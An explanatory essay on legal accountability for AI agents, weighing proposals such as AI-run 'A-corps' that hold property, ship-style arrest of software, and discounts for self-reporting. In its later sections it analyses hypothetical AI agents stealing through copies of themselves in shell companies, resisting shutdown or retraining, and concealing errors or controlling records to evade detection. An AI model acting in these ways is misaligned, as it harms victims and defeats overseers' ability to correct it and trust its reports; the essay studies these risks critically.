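In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, with legislation due in 2027. The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. This would answer part of DeBardeleben's complaint about timing, because a company would need the limits and reviews in place before a breach to have a defence. The responsibility gap would remain if a company took every reasonable step and its agent did harm anyway.

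### Giving a machine something to lose

All these arrangements act on people. Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think this won't be enough. They imagine a shop assistant who goes on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only his employer, Wal-Mart. Punishing Wal-Mart makes sense if it encouraged him or could easily have stopped him. Often neither is true, while he could have prevented the murders simply by choosing not to commit them. They expect AI agents to be in his position more and more often, because nobody can watch everything an agent does without losing the benefit of having one.

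One proposal is a kind of company called an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The AI in charge could give its subordinates limited permissions to use the certificate.

The certificate would lead investigators back to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues call this *thin* identity, and it would deal with the case of the householder, at least for AIs that use the certificate. They also want *thick* identity, which means sorting AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalize whatever made the choice. They expect this sorting to emerge from ownership, and don't think lawmakers can do it themselves. Whatever its goals, an AI needs money, energy and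 computing power, and an A-corp would hold these resources. An AI running an A-corp would therefore avoid sharing control with AIs that might spend the resources on something else, and would avoid wrongdoing that could lead a court to take them.

DeBardeleben doubts that this applies to present systems, most of which have no lasting interest in their own future. Arbel and colleagues can reply that an agent needn't care about itself to have a reason to obey the law, as long as it is trying to complete a project that a fine would stop. They have built a website where visitors can watch language models change their choices as the legal penalties change. This is evidence that a model can take account of a penalty it has just read about, but much weaker evidence that an agent would pass up a real theft to protect property it would need next year.

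*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal without claiming that machines are really persons. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide and assign as it finds useful. For example, an AI might be subject to sanctions without having a vote. Accountability depends most on the AI having an address, meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

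Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship. If the ship's owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and if nobody comes to defend it, the court can sell it to pay the claim.

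The ship is a good precedent for compensation but not for deterrence. Arresting it puts pressure on the owner, who wants it back, and compensates the claimant if the owner stays away, but it does not deter the ship itself. With an ownerless agent, there is no one to put pressure on. Seizing the agent's money would compensate the victim for as long as the money lasted, but would deter the agent only if the theory behind A-corps is right.

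### Copies and successors

Arbel and colleagues use a story about twins to explain why identity matters. Whenever Betty misbehaves, her sister Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and may give Betty all her property before a court can take it. To deter this pair, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

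Copies of an AI could easily resemble the second pair. If a thousand copies share an aim, switching one off does little to hinder that aim. Taking money works better, because the shared project loses the same £50,000 whichever copy held it. This gives the A-corp an advantage over shutting a system down.

However, the threat of losing money works only if an A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp owns £50,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and losing all of it. By the deterrence condition, this should deter it from thefts of up to £10,000. But suppose the AI that runs it persuades its owner to set up a second A-corp with £1,000, puts a copy of itself in charge, and has the copy commit the theft and pass on the proceeds. The threat now deters only thefts of up to £200. Human fraudsters use shell companies in the same way, but they need a reliable accomplice, whereas a copy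 of the AI might already share its aims. Courts can sometimes recover property that a debtor has given away, and the law could require every A-corp to keep a large deposit. But with a 20 per cent chance of being caught, each A-corp would need a deposit of £50,000 to deter a £10,000 theft, which would make A-corps too expensive for many ordinary jobs.

Another difficulty is that an AI's goals can change before a penalty arrives. Suppose the AI running an A-corp steals in January, its makers retrain it in March, and a court fines the company in June. If the AI expected retraining to replace its goals, it expected the company's money to stop serving them by March, so the prospect of a fine in June would not deter it. The disloyal payments agent that knew the firm would replace it next month was in the same position. If retraining wouldn't change the AI's goals, the fine could deter it, but then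 retraining does little to correct it. So the more freely people can rewrite an AI's goals, the less a future penalty deters it. Owning property would also give an AI more reason to resist being rewritten, and Arbel and colleagues list resistance to changed goals among the behaviours that AI developers already have to combat.

They also rely on selection, expecting badly run A-corps to waste their resources and fail. That would weed out incompetent companies and those that get caught, but not a company that steals successfully, which would have more money than its honest competitors.

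### A reason to hide

DeBardeleben's strongest objection to giving AI systems a stake in their own future is that they might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep their authority. As with the bookkeeper who learned to forge invoices, a larger penalty gives them more reason to conceal what they have done. It could also lead them to hide honest mistakes. A payments agent that accidentally pays an invoice twice has a reason to hide the error if it could lose the computing power it needs, but not if it has nothing to lose.

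A lower penalty for owning up would help. Suppose an A-corp discovers that it has caused some harm, that others have a chance *p* of finding out, and that it would then pay *S*. If it pays only *R* when it reports itself, it does better to report when

R < p × S

With *p* at 20 per cent and *S* at £50,000, *R* has to be under £10,000. This discount hardly weakens the original deterrent, because the company already expected to lose £10,000 on average by keeping quiet. But if the harm came to £30,000, the victim would be £20,000 short unless the owner or an insurer paid the rest. Australia seems to be considering something similar. According to Head Topics, AI companies there that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

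The discount works less well as concealment gets better. If the A-corp can get *p* down to 2 per cent, *R* has to be below £1,000, and a penalty that small will not deter much. Humans who hide things usually leave evidence with colleagues and in letters and bank records. An AI that controls its company's records, and whose subordinates are all copies of itself, might leave very little evidence that it hadn't chosen to leave. The certificate would show that the company had made a payment, but not that the payment was a theft.

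### Which assumptions each arrangement supports

These arrangements support the three assumptions behind trust in a machine to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Capability | Reliability | No deliberate betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural trust: limits, independent review, reversal | Little | Strong support | Strong support while the reviewer is independent and the limits hold |
| Liability for the maker or user | Some, through testing before sale | Some | Some, if the company doesn't profit from the betrayal |
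| Mandatory reporting of incidents | Little | Some, through a fuller record | Some, for betrayals that somebody detects |
| Seizing an AI's money or software | None | None | Little, though it may pay the victim |
| A-corps | A little, if incompetent companies fail | Some | Uncertain, and weakest against copying and concealment |

The condition on liability matters most for services like the sponsored booking assistant. A taxi maker loses money when its software injures a cyclist, so liability gives it a reason to prevent injuries. The maker of the sponsored assistant gains whenever the traveller takes an overpriced hotel, and it loses only if she notices and can prove it. Limits and reviews don't help her much either if the same company designs them, because it doesn't want to catch what it built the assistant to do, so she needs a reviewer who answers to somebody else.

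A-corps are the only proposal in the table meant to give the machine its own reason not to betray anyone. This would be most valuable where checks fail, but A-corps need many of the same checks. A court can fine an A-corp only if somebody notices a theft and can show which company's certificate authorised it. That requires logs the AI can't alter and a reviewer that isn't one of its copies. A firm with these can already stop many thefts before the money leaves, whether or not its payments agent owns anything.
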